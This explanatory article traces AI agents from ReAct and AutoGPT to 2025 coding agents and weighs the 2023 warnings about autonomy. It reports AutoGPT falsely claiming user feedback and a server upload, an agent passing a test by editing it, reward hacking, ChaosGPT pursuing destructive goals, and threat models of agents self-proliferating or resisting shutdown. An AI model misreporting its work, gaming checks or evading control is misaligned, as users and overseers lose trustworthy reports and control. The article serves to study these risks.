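# Autonomous AI agents from AutoGPT (2023) to the coding agents of 2025, and the warnings about autonomy

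## What is an AI agent, and why did autonomy become an issue in 2023?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes a series of actions towards a goal and receives the result of each before choosing the next. A chatbot asked to fix a broken program gives advice, but an agent may fix the program itself, because it can open, change and run the files. Agents became widely known in spring 2023 with AutoGPT, a free program that failed at most of what people asked it to do. Two years later, coding agents, which read, edit and run code in a software project, could finish tasks that take a skilled person hours. Since 2023, people have argued about how much agents should do without anyone directing or checking them, and about whether the alarm of that year was justified.

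### From text to action

A language model calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It builds an answer by adding that piece and repeating the calculation. Nobody writes down the rules it follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that such models learn from examples. The training procedure runs large amounts of data through a network of simple connected units and adjusts the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. During ordinary use, the connections stay the same and only the input text changes. The amount of text a model can take into account at once is called its context window. Instructions, the user's request and the record of everything so far have to fit inside it, and anything outside it has no influence on the output.

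A model on its own produces only text. It can write a command to delete a file, but the file stays where it is until other software runs the command. The ordinary software that runs a model's actions is called a scaffold, and it turns the model into an agent by repeating three steps. First, the scaffold prompts the model, which writes a thought (a sentence or two about what to do next) and an action. Then the scaffold runs the action. Finally, it adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. The cycle continues until the model writes that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on the number of steps.

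The action is usually a tool call, a structured request from the model for the scaffold to do something, such as run a command or open a page. The call names the tool and gives the details it needs, such as "open file" and the name of the file. A model can use only the tools its scaffold offers, so whoever writes the scaffold decides what the agent can access or change.

In this invented example of the cycle, a small program calculates the price of an order and should take 10% off any order of $100 or more, but one of its automatic tests fails. The agent must find the cause, fix it and confirm the fix. The model first makes a tool call to run the tests, and the scaffold returns a message that an order of exactly $100 should have cost $90 but came out at $100. The model writes that the discount rule probably leaves out orders of exactly $100, and requests the file. The scaffold returns the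 file, which has a line that gives the discount only when the total is greater than 100. The model requests an edit that changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". It then runs the tests again, and they pass.

A chatbot could have suggested the same edit, but the user would then have had to find the file, paste in the change, run the tests and report back if something else broke. The agent's scaffold handles these steps, so a wrong first guess leads to another turn of the cycle, when it might have taken up a person's afternoon. But the agent could also make the test pass by changing it to expect $100, which would leave the program just as wrong as before.

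People who work on AI agents disagree about what counts as one. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces inconsistent uses of the word "agent" in computer science back to the 1970s and finds that companies still differ. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system works independently on the user's behalf, while that of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's study of real use, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adopted a broader definition, any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, is stricter. It includes only products that can reliably manage at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and can change things on a computer as well as read them. A chatbot that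 runs one web search and then answers could therefore count as an agent in Anthropic's study but not in the Index. Claims that agents "work" or "fail" may likewise be about quite different systems.

### The ReAct paper

In October 2022, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at Princeton and Google, gave the cycle of thought, action and result its usual form and its name, which joins "reason" and "act". Language models had already been connected to the outside world. WebGPT had operated a web browser in 2021, and *ReAct* credits Inner Monologue, a robotics project from earlier in 2022, as the first system of this sort to feed results back to the model in a closed loop, to which *ReAct* added free-form thought.

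The formal version is short. At step *t* the agent has a context *c*<sub>t</sub>, the list of all observations and actions so far:

*c*<sub>t</sub> = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>t−1</sub>, *a*<sub>t−1</sub>, *o*<sub>t</sub>)

A policy, written π(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *c*<sub>t</sub>), gives the probability of each possible next action given that context. An ordinary agent picks from a set *A* of actions on its environment, such as "search" or "open the drawer". ReAct enlarges the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An item from *L*, called a thought, is added to the context but changes nothing outside the system and brings back no observation. Since every later action depends on the context, a thought such as "the page does not mention the eastern sector, so look that up" makes a sensible next action more likely.

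That thought comes, roughly, from one of the worked examples the researchers wrote to show the model the pattern. The question asks for the elevation of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient period of mountain building, extends. No single Wikipedia page held the answer, so the example begins with a search for the orogeny and a lookup of "eastern sector" on that page, which shows that it extends into the High Plains. A search for the High Plains then returns an ambiguous entry, and another for the American region gives the answer, 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The model, Google's PaLM-540B, received six such examples for one set of questions and three for another, and the main experiments involved no further training.

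Yao and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, used to compare systems. HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, and Fever contains claims to confirm or refute. ALFWorld is a text game about finding and moving household objects, and WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products. The scores below are percentages of tasks done correctly.

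| Benchmark | Thoughts only | Actions only | ReAct | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 | 67.5 (best specially trained system) |
| Fever | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 89.5 (best specially trained system) |
| ALFWorld | – | 45 | 71 | 37 (system trained on expert play) |
| WebShop | – | 30.1 | 40.0 | 59.6 (human experts) |

The gains are large on tasks that require many actions but modest on those that mainly require an answer. On HotpotQA, the model did slightly better when it reasoned from memory without looking anything up. The ALFWorld figure of 71 slightly overstates the method's performance because it comes from the best of six versions of the prompt, which averaged 57. Even the worst version, at 48, beat the best run without thoughts.

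On WebShop, ReAct with a single worked example outperformed a system that had learned from human demonstrations and then from reinforcement learning on more than 10,000 shopping instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. In 2022, a good prompt could beat that kind of training, but Yao and colleagues expected stronger agents to come from combining the two. They had a hint of this in their own data. After training on just 3,000 successful runs, a version of PaLM with 8 billion connections did better on HotpotQA than a version with 62 billion that had not been trained for the task, whatever prompt the larger version was given.

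The ReAct researchers read 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, half of them ReAct runs and half reasoning from memory. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including cases where the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% began with a search that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. A system that builds each step on the last therefore needs some way to detect its own errors.

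*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation of ReAct's success. In its experiments, the gains on tasks such as ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task to be solved, not from mixing thoughts with actions or from what the thoughts contained. Changes as small as swapping in synonyms disrupted the results. If this is right, the 2022 scores are a poor guide to how such an agent would handle unfamiliar tasks, which the public would soon give to AutoGPT. The criticism does not rule out the loop as a way to build agents, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on 3D printing, still describes the same sequence of thought, action and observation, with a tool call as the action.

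### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Autonomy is how much a system does, and for how long, without a person directing or checking it. Its three parts are the length of the task, the amount of supervision, and the reach of the actions the system may take. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use the word only for supervision and treat the other two as separate properties, goal complexity and efficacy. Separating them is useful even under the broader definition, because each can change independently.

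Length means the time a skilled person would need for the task, not the time the software runs. Researchers now use a "time horizon" based on this measure to track progress. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stops or someone interrupts it lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic found that in early January 2026, only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Yet one of the models available by then could, by an outside estimate, complete half of the test tasks that take a person nearly five hours. These figures measure different things, and the gap between them partly reflects how often people step in.

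In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels of autonomy, defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that developers can deliberately choose the level, whatever the system is capable of. Users also choose how closely to supervise an agent. Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user switches that off. In Anthropic's data, new users let it run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure whether users caught the mistakes that mattered.

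An agent's reach is what its actions can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars on its own. Staufer and colleagues note that a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly. In 2022, the ReAct team warned that a model connected to the web or to physical equipment might look up private information or take harmful actions, and they limited their experiments to Wikipedia and a simulated shop.

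In the example of the failing test, the task is short, perhaps ten minutes' work for a programmer. With the same model and the same bug, a person might approve every command or only glance at the finished edit the next morning. The agent might have access to one folder on a laptop, or it might be able to send its edit to the shop's live website, where a mistake would charge customers the wrong price. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) states the general rule that the more autonomous a system is, the more control people give up.

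### March 2023

Until the spring of 2023, mostly researchers were concerned with this. Yao and colleagues had published code that ran their method on GPT-3, so outsiders could already build such agents, but few people had reason to try. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model that other developers could use in their own software. Sixteen days later Toran Bruce Richards, founder of a small video-game company called Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT. IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* describes it as splitting a user's goal into subtasks and working through them without the prompts a chatbot would need. It was free to download, so hobbyists could now run an autonomous agent at home, using a model whose limits nobody yet knew. Richards said that his program turned "an advanced auto-complete" into an independent agent, and DirectIndustry (2023) reported that he also said human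 supervision should remain essential.

Warnings about autonomous AI followed in the same months, and people still disagree about them. Some think they were premature, because the agents of 2023 could barely finish simple errands and the alarm drew attention and political effort to a mainly theoretical danger. Others think the warnings were early but pointed to a real danger, because the loop was sound and the models, which were its weak part, were improving quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks useless or even harmful rules and waiting for proof can leave a society exposed. People also disagree about what evidence would settle the dispute. An agent that can work for hours unsupervised supports a warning about capability, but a warning about harm needs evidence of harm. A forecast can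 also be right about the direction of change and still be wrong by years about the date.

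## How did AutoGPT and BabyAGI work, and why did they fail?

AutoGPT became famous before most people knew whether it worked. On 13 April, *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reported that it had collected 44,000 stars in seven days on GitHub, a code-sharing site where a star is a kind of public bookmark. By 21 April it had more than 100,000. The project's own page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, described the program as experimental, said it would pursue "whatever goal you set", and warned that the newest version might often be broken.

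BabyAGI appeared the same week. According to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capital investor in Seattle, had noticed people asking ChatGPT to act as their start-up's co-founder and wanted to automate the whole process. A friend came up with the name, a joke on "artificial general intelligence". Both programs ran on GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, which people could already use through ChatGPT, so only the scaffold was new.

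### One cycle of AutoGPT

The user first names the agent, describes its role and gives it up to five goals. The scaffold puts these into a long prompt. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the full prompt for an agent named Story-GPT, whose only goal was to write a short story about flowers. The prompt lists constraints after the goal. The model must make its decisions without help from the user, and it should save important information to files because its short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words.

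The prompt then gives a numbered list of 20 permitted commands. The model can search Google, open a website, read, write or delete files, run a Python program, start a second GPT agent and send it messages, or post a tweet. It can also do nothing, or declare the task complete, which shuts the program down. The version in *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), dated 19 April, also lets the model type commands directly to the computer's operating system.

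The prompt ends with the required format for the reply. The model fills in a thought, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of its own work and a short summary for the user, then names one command and the inputs it needs. The reply must be in JSON, a text format that programs can read, so that the scaffold can find the command without interpreting prose. This format adds a plan and self-criticism to ReAct's pattern of thought and action.

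In the flower run, the model's first reply contained a seven-point plan that began with research and ended with tweeting the finished story to the user. The criticism was a reminder to avoid clichés, and the command was a Google search for types of flowers and their meanings. By default, AutoGPT pauses here and asks for permission. The user can approve the command, approve the next hundred at once, or type a comment. Once the user approves, the scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the record (here, that white roses mean innocence and yellow ones jealousy), and prompts the model to choose the next command.

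The scaffold also saves each reply and result in a longer-term memory, usually a vector database. Software turns each stored passage into a list of numbers, and passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Before the next step, the scaffold finds the passages closest to the current situation and adds them to the prompt. The forum user who reconstructed this process believed he had found a bug. The prompt also included the recent history, so the model's last reply seemed to appear twice on every turn, taking up limited space.

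### BabyAGI's list of tasks

AutoGPT's model rewrites its plan in every reply and chooses one command at a time. BabyAGI keeps the plan in a task list outside the model and splits the work into three separate requests. The script first sends the model the top task on the list, along with the overall objective and stored results from earlier tasks, and saves the answer. It then sends that answer and the current list back to the model to generate new tasks. In the third request, the model puts the list in a better order, and the script starts again with the task now at the top. Nakajima's simplified version did this in 105 lines of code, which helped make it popular.

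The original program only wrote text, so its separate list could help it remember its plan but not act on it. If the task was "research competitors", the model wrote a paragraph about competitors from memory, without searching the web. The software company LangChain built its own version, and its *BabyAGI* page states that without added tools the program draws up a list of tasks successfully but gives no concrete results when it carries them out. By the definition used here, the original was barely an agent, since the only results it received were its own earlier answers.

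The list was also unstable because the model could rewrite it after every task. Avram Piltch, who tested both programs for Tom's Hardware in April 2023, asked BabyAGI for five tutorials on Windows 11. It listed five and wrote the first. Then it changed the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes on a topic it had covered two steps earlier. It never stopped on its own, so Piltch had to interrupt it from the keyboard. LangChain's version stopped when the list was empty or after a set number of rounds.

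### The failing test again

Suppose a user gives AutoGPT the shop program from the earlier example, which wrongly denies the discount to orders of exactly $100, and asks it to find and fix the bug. AutoGPT could have succeeded. Kahn reported that several people had used similar programs to write, test and debug software. The unsuccessful run below is invented, but AutoGPT's commands allowed every mistake in it.

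The model starts with a web search about failing tests, much as it did for the flower story, which wastes time but does no other harm. Then it reads the file and finds the line that gives the discount only above $100. But none of its commands can change a single line, so it has to write out the entire file again to make the edit, and it may alter or drop something else as it does so.

Now the model needs to run the tests. It should use the command that runs a Python file, but it picks "evaluate code", which sounds just as suitable. That command sends the code to a language model and returns an opinion on it. The forum user complained about this, since asking a model to work out what a program does without running it amounts to asking it to guess. The command returns plausible suggestions for improvement without running any tests, and the model rewrites the file to follow them.

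A dozen steps later, the first edit has dropped out of the recent history. The memory search returns passages about discounts, including an early plan that still begins with "find the bug", so the model opens the file and starts again. It either continues until the user loses patience or declares the task complete because all the tests pass. The scaffold accepts this and shuts down. The original BabyAGI would not have got this far, because it could not open the file. It would have written a paragraph on common causes of failing tests and added "review the discount rules" to its task list.

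### Loops and lost work

Users' most visible complaint was that the agents got stuck. Xiao collected tweets from people who had left AutoGPT running all night and found it still repeating the same loop in the morning. He attributed this to the model's small set of commands and to GPT-4 not being good enough at dividing a large task into pieces those commands could handle. Other developers blamed memory, saying the program repeated work because it did not keep track of what it had already done. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, said such agents went "off the rails" because of their limited context window.

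Standard GPT-4 had a small context window of about 8,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), or roughly 6,000 English words. AutoGPT's long prompt, the recalled passages, the text of any web page and the model's next reply all had to fit in it. The vector database was supposed to help, but a similarity search finds passages on the same subject as the current step. It won't necessarily find the one line recording that the step is already finished.

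Xiao thought the database was excessive. Because every step costs money, an agent rarely collects more than a few thousand memories, and an ordinary computer can search all of them in under a second, while each call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds. After working through a task by hand, the forum user saw no need for long-term memory yet, and got better results by keeping the recent steps in chronological order.

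But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the model in the ReAct experiments got stuck in the same way on short runs, when everything still fit in its context window. When one person set AutoGPT to manage a share portfolio, it drew up a plan and then chose the command to do nothing. He told it to find some shares worth buying. It replied that it first had to analyse the current state of the portfolio, which was the first item of the plan it had just failed to start. A larger window would not have helped, because his instruction was still in the prompt and the model couldn't turn its plan into a next action.

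### Invented results and unchecked success

The clearest cases of AutoGPT inventing results come from Piltch's tests for Tom's Hardware. He asked it for a Windows tutorial, and after a first draft it generated a plan to test the tutorial on a sample group of users. He approved the step because he was curious how it would find any. About ten seconds later it reported that it had refined the tutorial based on the feedback, though the text had barely changed. In another session, its plan included uploading web pages to a server. It had no command for doing this and no password, but it later reported that the transfer had succeeded.

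ReAct had reduced fabrication by giving the model results from outside itself, and AutoGPT weakened that safeguard. Several of its commands sent a question to another language model and returned the answer in the same place as a search result or an error message. If the main model queried a second agent about users' opinions of the tutorial, it would receive a made-up opinion that wasn't labeled as such. That may be what happened to Piltch, who concluded that the only user consulted was AutoGPT itself. The forum user removed the extra agents from his version, which then needed only about half as many calls to the model.

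The self-criticism in each reply was meant to catch errors, but the same model wrote both the work and the criticism. In Piltch's most successful session, AutoGPT took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to make a three-page website for an invented company. Piltch had told it to say in the privacy policy that the company collects no user data. Its output included a reminder that the policy had to be absolutely accurate, but the policy it then wrote said the company might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour. It also invented a team of experienced developers. A human designer would have asked what the company did, but AutoGPT's instructions didn't allow it to ask.

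A program can check whether an order of $100 comes to $90, but few of the goals people gave AutoGPT could be checked that way. Nobody can write a short test for a good business plan or an interesting podcast outline, so the loop had no outside signal that it was going wrong or that it was finished. Piltch listed "stop" among his goals to make sure the program would end.

### The cost of a step

Every pass through the loop meant another paid call to OpenAI. Xiao worked out the price for GPT-4 at the rates of April 2023, which were $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of reply. He assumed that each step filled the 8,000-token window, four-fifths of it with prompt:

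- prompt: 6,400 tokens × $0.03 / 1,000 = $0.192
- reply: 1,600 tokens × $0.06 / 1,000 = $0.096
- one step: $0.288
- 50 steps: $14.40

Xiao wrote that 50 steps was a common average for a small task, but he gave no data for this. A run that didn't fill the context window would also have cost less. Piltch estimated that a single request might cost a fraction of a cent. Even so, an endless loop could become expensive. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental large bills were the most immediate risk of these programs.

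Xiao's deeper objection was that AutoGPT could not save a successful series of actions for reuse. Someone who paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe and later wanted one for Thanksgiving would have to pay the same again, whereas a programmer who has solved a problem once can rerun the solution for almost nothing.

### How small errors add up

Even an agent that avoids all these problems must get many steps right in a row. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened before, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of success is then *p*<sup>n</sup>. At 95% reliability per step, which would be respectable for a chatbot's answers, an agent completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds about 61% of the time.

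| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The calculation explains why, in 2023, the same GPT-4 could seem so impressive in conversation and so useless in AutoGPT. A person chatting with the model discards the bad answers, whereas in the loop they become the basis for the next step. The table also suggests that agents could improve suddenly. A rise in the success rate per step from 95% to 99% might be hard to notice in a chat, yet it makes success on a 50-step task almost eight times as likely.

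The model is much too simple to take literally, and its largest omission is that agents can correct their mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, an error rate of 5% per step effectively falls to 1%. Ignoring the extra steps that repairs take, its chance of success over 50 steps rises from 8% to 61%, even though its first attempts are no better. An agent that can run a test and read the error message therefore has a large advantage over one that can only criticise itself.

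Errors are also not independent. One invented fact early in a run can spoil everything after it, and a model that has chosen a useless command once is likely to choose it again. Reliability also varies between tasks. If steps always worked in half the tasks and worked 90% of the time in the other half, the average reliability would still be 95%, but the agent would finish about half of the 50-step tasks. Many wrong steps, such as an unnecessary web search, do no damage. The philosopher Toby Ord later tried describing real agents' performance with a constant failure rate, but for AutoGPT the calculation mainly shows why long tasks were so likely to fail.

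### What the tests of 2023 found

Three benchmarks published in the second half of 2023 measured how often AI agents failed, and one of them included AutoGPT.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 466 questions that are simple in principle but tedious to answer. An easy one asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government health website. A hard one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The system has to identify the astronaut who appears smaller, find the group he trained with, and work out which member spent the least time in space and how many minutes that was. Each question has one short correct answer, so software can mark the answers. People got 92% right, taking about 6 minutes on the simplest questions and 17 on the most complex.

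GPT-4 with plugins, add-ons for jobs such as browsing and calculation, got 15%. That figure flatters it a little, because a researcher chose suitable plugins by hand for each question. AutoGPT had to choose its own tools. Mialon and colleagues, one of whom worked at AutoGPT, called its results disappointing and noted that it was slow. They suspected the way it prompted GPT-4 and thought it deserved a new test. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) gives scores by level of difficulty, in per cent:

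| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7 | 1.9 | 0 | 4.0 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 15.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by hand | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 14.6 |

Putting GPT-4 into AutoGPT's loop therefore helped it answer only about one more question in a hundred correctly. The loop improved results on the easiest questions but seems to have worsened them on those of middle difficulty. Level 1 questions took their writers no more than about five steps. If AutoGPT also needed five, a score of 15% would imply that each step worked only about 68% of the time, far below the 95% in the calculation above. This estimate is crude, since software may take a different route from a person, but it suggests that AutoGPT usually failed well before step 50.

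*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents' actions as well as their answers. It set 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a shop's management system. One task was to post a question about whether one needs a car in New York. Software checked whether the post existed in the right forum with the right content, so an agent could not pass by claiming success. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of the tasks, taking 110 seconds per task on average. The best agent, which used GPT-4 and reasoned before each action, completed 14.41%.

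Some of the tasks were impossible, so the researchers first told the models to stop if they met one. GPT-4 then gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that could be done. Removing the instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%, but GPT-4 then recognised fewer of the impossible tasks. GPT-3.5 tended to invent answers, repeat invalid actions or run out of steps, much as AutoGPT's users had described. Success on one task was also a poor guide to success on a near copy of it. GPT-4 completed every version in only 4 of 61 groups of tasks that differed only in details such as a name. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models were poor at exploring and at recovering from failure.

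The third benchmark, SWE-bench, came out in October 2023. It consists of 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and a proposed fix counts only if the project's own tests pass. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of them. There is no human score for comparison, although programmers had already fixed every one of the problems. The result is also weaker evidence about agents than the results of the other two benchmarks, because the model was given a selection of files and had to write its fix in one attempt, without running the tests. Coding agents later did far better on the same benchmark.

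Later scores help show how much of the failure was due to the scaffold. *WebOperator* (2025) lists a simple GPT-4 agent at 15.0% on WebArena and another GPT-4 agent, AWM, at 35.5%. AWM saves routines that have worked and reuses them, which is close to the ability Xiao had found lacking in AutoGPT. A better scaffold could more than double a GPT-4 agent's score, but the result was still less than half the students' score. On GAIA's 165 public questions, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists an agent using Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, at 64.8%. An agent using a slightly older Claude model scored 64.2% for $122.49, or about 74 cents a question.

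### ChaosGPT and the end of the craze

The best-known AutoGPT agent, ChaosGPT, was a stunt. In April 2023 a user gave it five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets about humankind. Web search and tweeting were standard AutoGPT commands, and ChaosGPT had the same weaknesses as the agents that couldn't finish a tutorial. But it did show that an agent given a plainly malicious goal would start working on it.

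By late 2023 most people had stopped using AutoGPT and BabyAGI. Their star counts don't reflect this, since few people remove a star. Significant Gravitas still raised $12 million from investors that October to continue developing AutoGPT. The original BabyAGI is now in an archive dated September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI* page, and Nakajima has used the name for a new project.

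## What did the 2023 warnings about autonomy say, and on what evidence?

The best-known warning of 2023, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, eight days before Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, so it was not a reaction to that program. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Researchers published longer and more careful documents later that year, some of which mentioned AutoGPT. By then ChaosGPT had posted tweets hostile to humankind, so it was easy to assume that the experts had similar programs in mind.

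The documents make several different claims, and evidence about one may have no bearing on another. Four of them can be checked:

- Claim A: the agents of 2023 were already dangerous.
- Claim B: within some years, models would carry out long tasks with little supervision.
- Claim C: such agents would exceed their authority, spread from computer to computer, or serve in attacks.
- Claim D: safeguards take time to build, so the work had to start before the capability arrived.

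### Claim A: already dangerous

None of the main documents made claim A. People who call the alarm premature often point out that the agents of 2023 could barely complete simple tasks, which is a good argument against that claim.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that this would not ban systems already on the market, which included GPT-4, so the institute probably did not see existing agents as the danger. The letter's words on autonomy also concern the future. *Using AI to cheat* (Coyne, 2023) quotes its question "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?"

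The open letter's wording was easy to misread. It opens in the present tense, with a warning that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks", which a hurried reader could take as a description of ChatGPT. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) includes the letter's accusation that AI companies are racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds".

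The research papers were more explicit about the limits of existing models. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) said that the models then in use "do not yet appear to possess dangerous capabilities" of the severe kind it warned about. It added that requiring licences for those models could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. In October, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) made the same judgement. It said that "current AI systems have limited autonomy" and called GPT-4 non-autonomous, although developers had quickly adapted it to browse the web and carry out chemistry experiments. This second paper was much more alarmed and was written mostly by university researchers, so the judgement probably did not just reflect the interests of the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft staff who contributed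 to the first.

Those chemistry experiments come closest to being evidence for claim A. Anderljung and colleagues cite a group that gave a language-model agent internet access and remote control of an automated laboratory. The group reported that the agent was sometimes willing to outline and carry out workable methods for making illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities were "starting to emerge", but they did not consider the models of the time severe risks.

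### Claim B: long tasks with little supervision

For claim B to come true, models have to become able to do long tasks, and people have to let them work unwatched.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) names nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, including "long-horizon planning". A model with this capability can make plans of many interdependent steps, adapt them to unexpected obstacles, and do both in unfamiliar settings without much trial and error. An agent that fixes a program by rerunning its tests until they pass would not meet this standard. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to watch for the capability but did not predict when it would appear.

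Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, came closest to arguing for claim B. They treat agency as a matter of degree and give it four marks:

- Underspecification: how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if someone had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
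- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time.

Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine has to type the queries, choose and read the papers, and write the review, while a more agentic system can do all of this when given only the subject.

Chan and colleagues expected systems to move in this direction even without a breakthrough. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular relationships between a model's performance and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. If companies kept building larger models, those models would probably act over longer periods and in more varied settings. Companies also had a reason to supervise them less, because work costs less when it needs fewer human decisions. Bengio and colleagues made the same argument, writing that companies, governments and armies might have to cut back on expensive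 human checks "or risk being outcompeted". Supervision could therefore shrink even if the agents had not become more trustworthy.

None of them gave a date by which claim B could be checked. Chan and colleagues explicitly did not claim that systems with far more agency than those already in development would be "coming soon". Bengio and colleagues called for taking seriously the possibility that systems would outperform people across many critical fields "within this decade or the next", which means by the end of the 2030s. Such systems would have to do much more than finish a long task. Anderljung and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous, partly because scores on AI benchmarks had risen faster than professional forecasters expected.

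### Claim C: exceeding authority, spreading and attacking

The fullest version of claim C, in Bengio and colleagues' paper, depends on several conditions. Someone has to build a highly capable autonomous system. The system has to pursue a harmful goal, either because a malicious person gave it one or because well-meaning developers failed to specify what they wanted. It then has to be skilled enough to win people's trust, obtain money, exploit security flaws or copy itself across the world's servers as a computer worm does. People would find it hard to stop only if all this happened. Almost every verb in the passage is "could" or "may", so a decade without such a case would not refute the claim, though a real case would support it.

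Shevlane and colleagues made part of this testable by defining "self-proliferation" as the ability to break out of a local environment, earn money, buy computing power with it and run many other AI systems. The money could come from online piecework or from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

The evidence that a system might pursue the wrong goal came mostly from games and questionnaires. Chan and colleagues cite a program trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. It left the course and drove in circles endlessly, which earned a high score without finishing the race. Researchers call this "reward hacking". Another study had found that further reinforcement learning could make language models more likely to express wishes such as gaining wealth or not being shut off. Chan and colleagues cautioned against reading too much into this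 because a model that expresses a wish may never act on it. Anderljung and colleagues thought it unclear whether models would develop a tendency to deceive their users, but rash to dismiss the possibility.

A person can use a model to carry out an attack even if the model has no strange goal of its own. The 2023 evidence for this risk was more direct, because models could already help write and debug code, and those skills are also useful for finding security flaws. Anderljung and colleagues recognized that this might end up helping defenders more than attackers, if defenders found and fixed the flaws first.

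The only percentage in this discussion comes from a 2022 survey cited by Shevlane and colleagues, in which 36% of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The figure is the share of researchers who held this view, not their estimate of the probability, and the question was not about agents in particular.

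### Claim D: starting before the capability

Claim D is about lead times. As an invented example, suppose good safeguards take five years to develop and dangerous agents might arrive in anything from three to fifteen. Waiting for proof would make the safeguards five years late whenever the agents arrived, while starting now would have them ready in most cases and at most two years late. The argument doesn't depend on an exact forecast, so people who refused to give a date for claim B could still call claim D urgent.

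Bengio and colleagues wanted preparation for the largest risks "well before they materialize". They compared AI with climate change, which took decades to acknowledge and confront, and feared that for AI "decades could be too long". They also wrote that nobody yet knew how to make advanced autonomous systems safe, or how to test whether they were safe. The pause letter quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and added, "That point is now."

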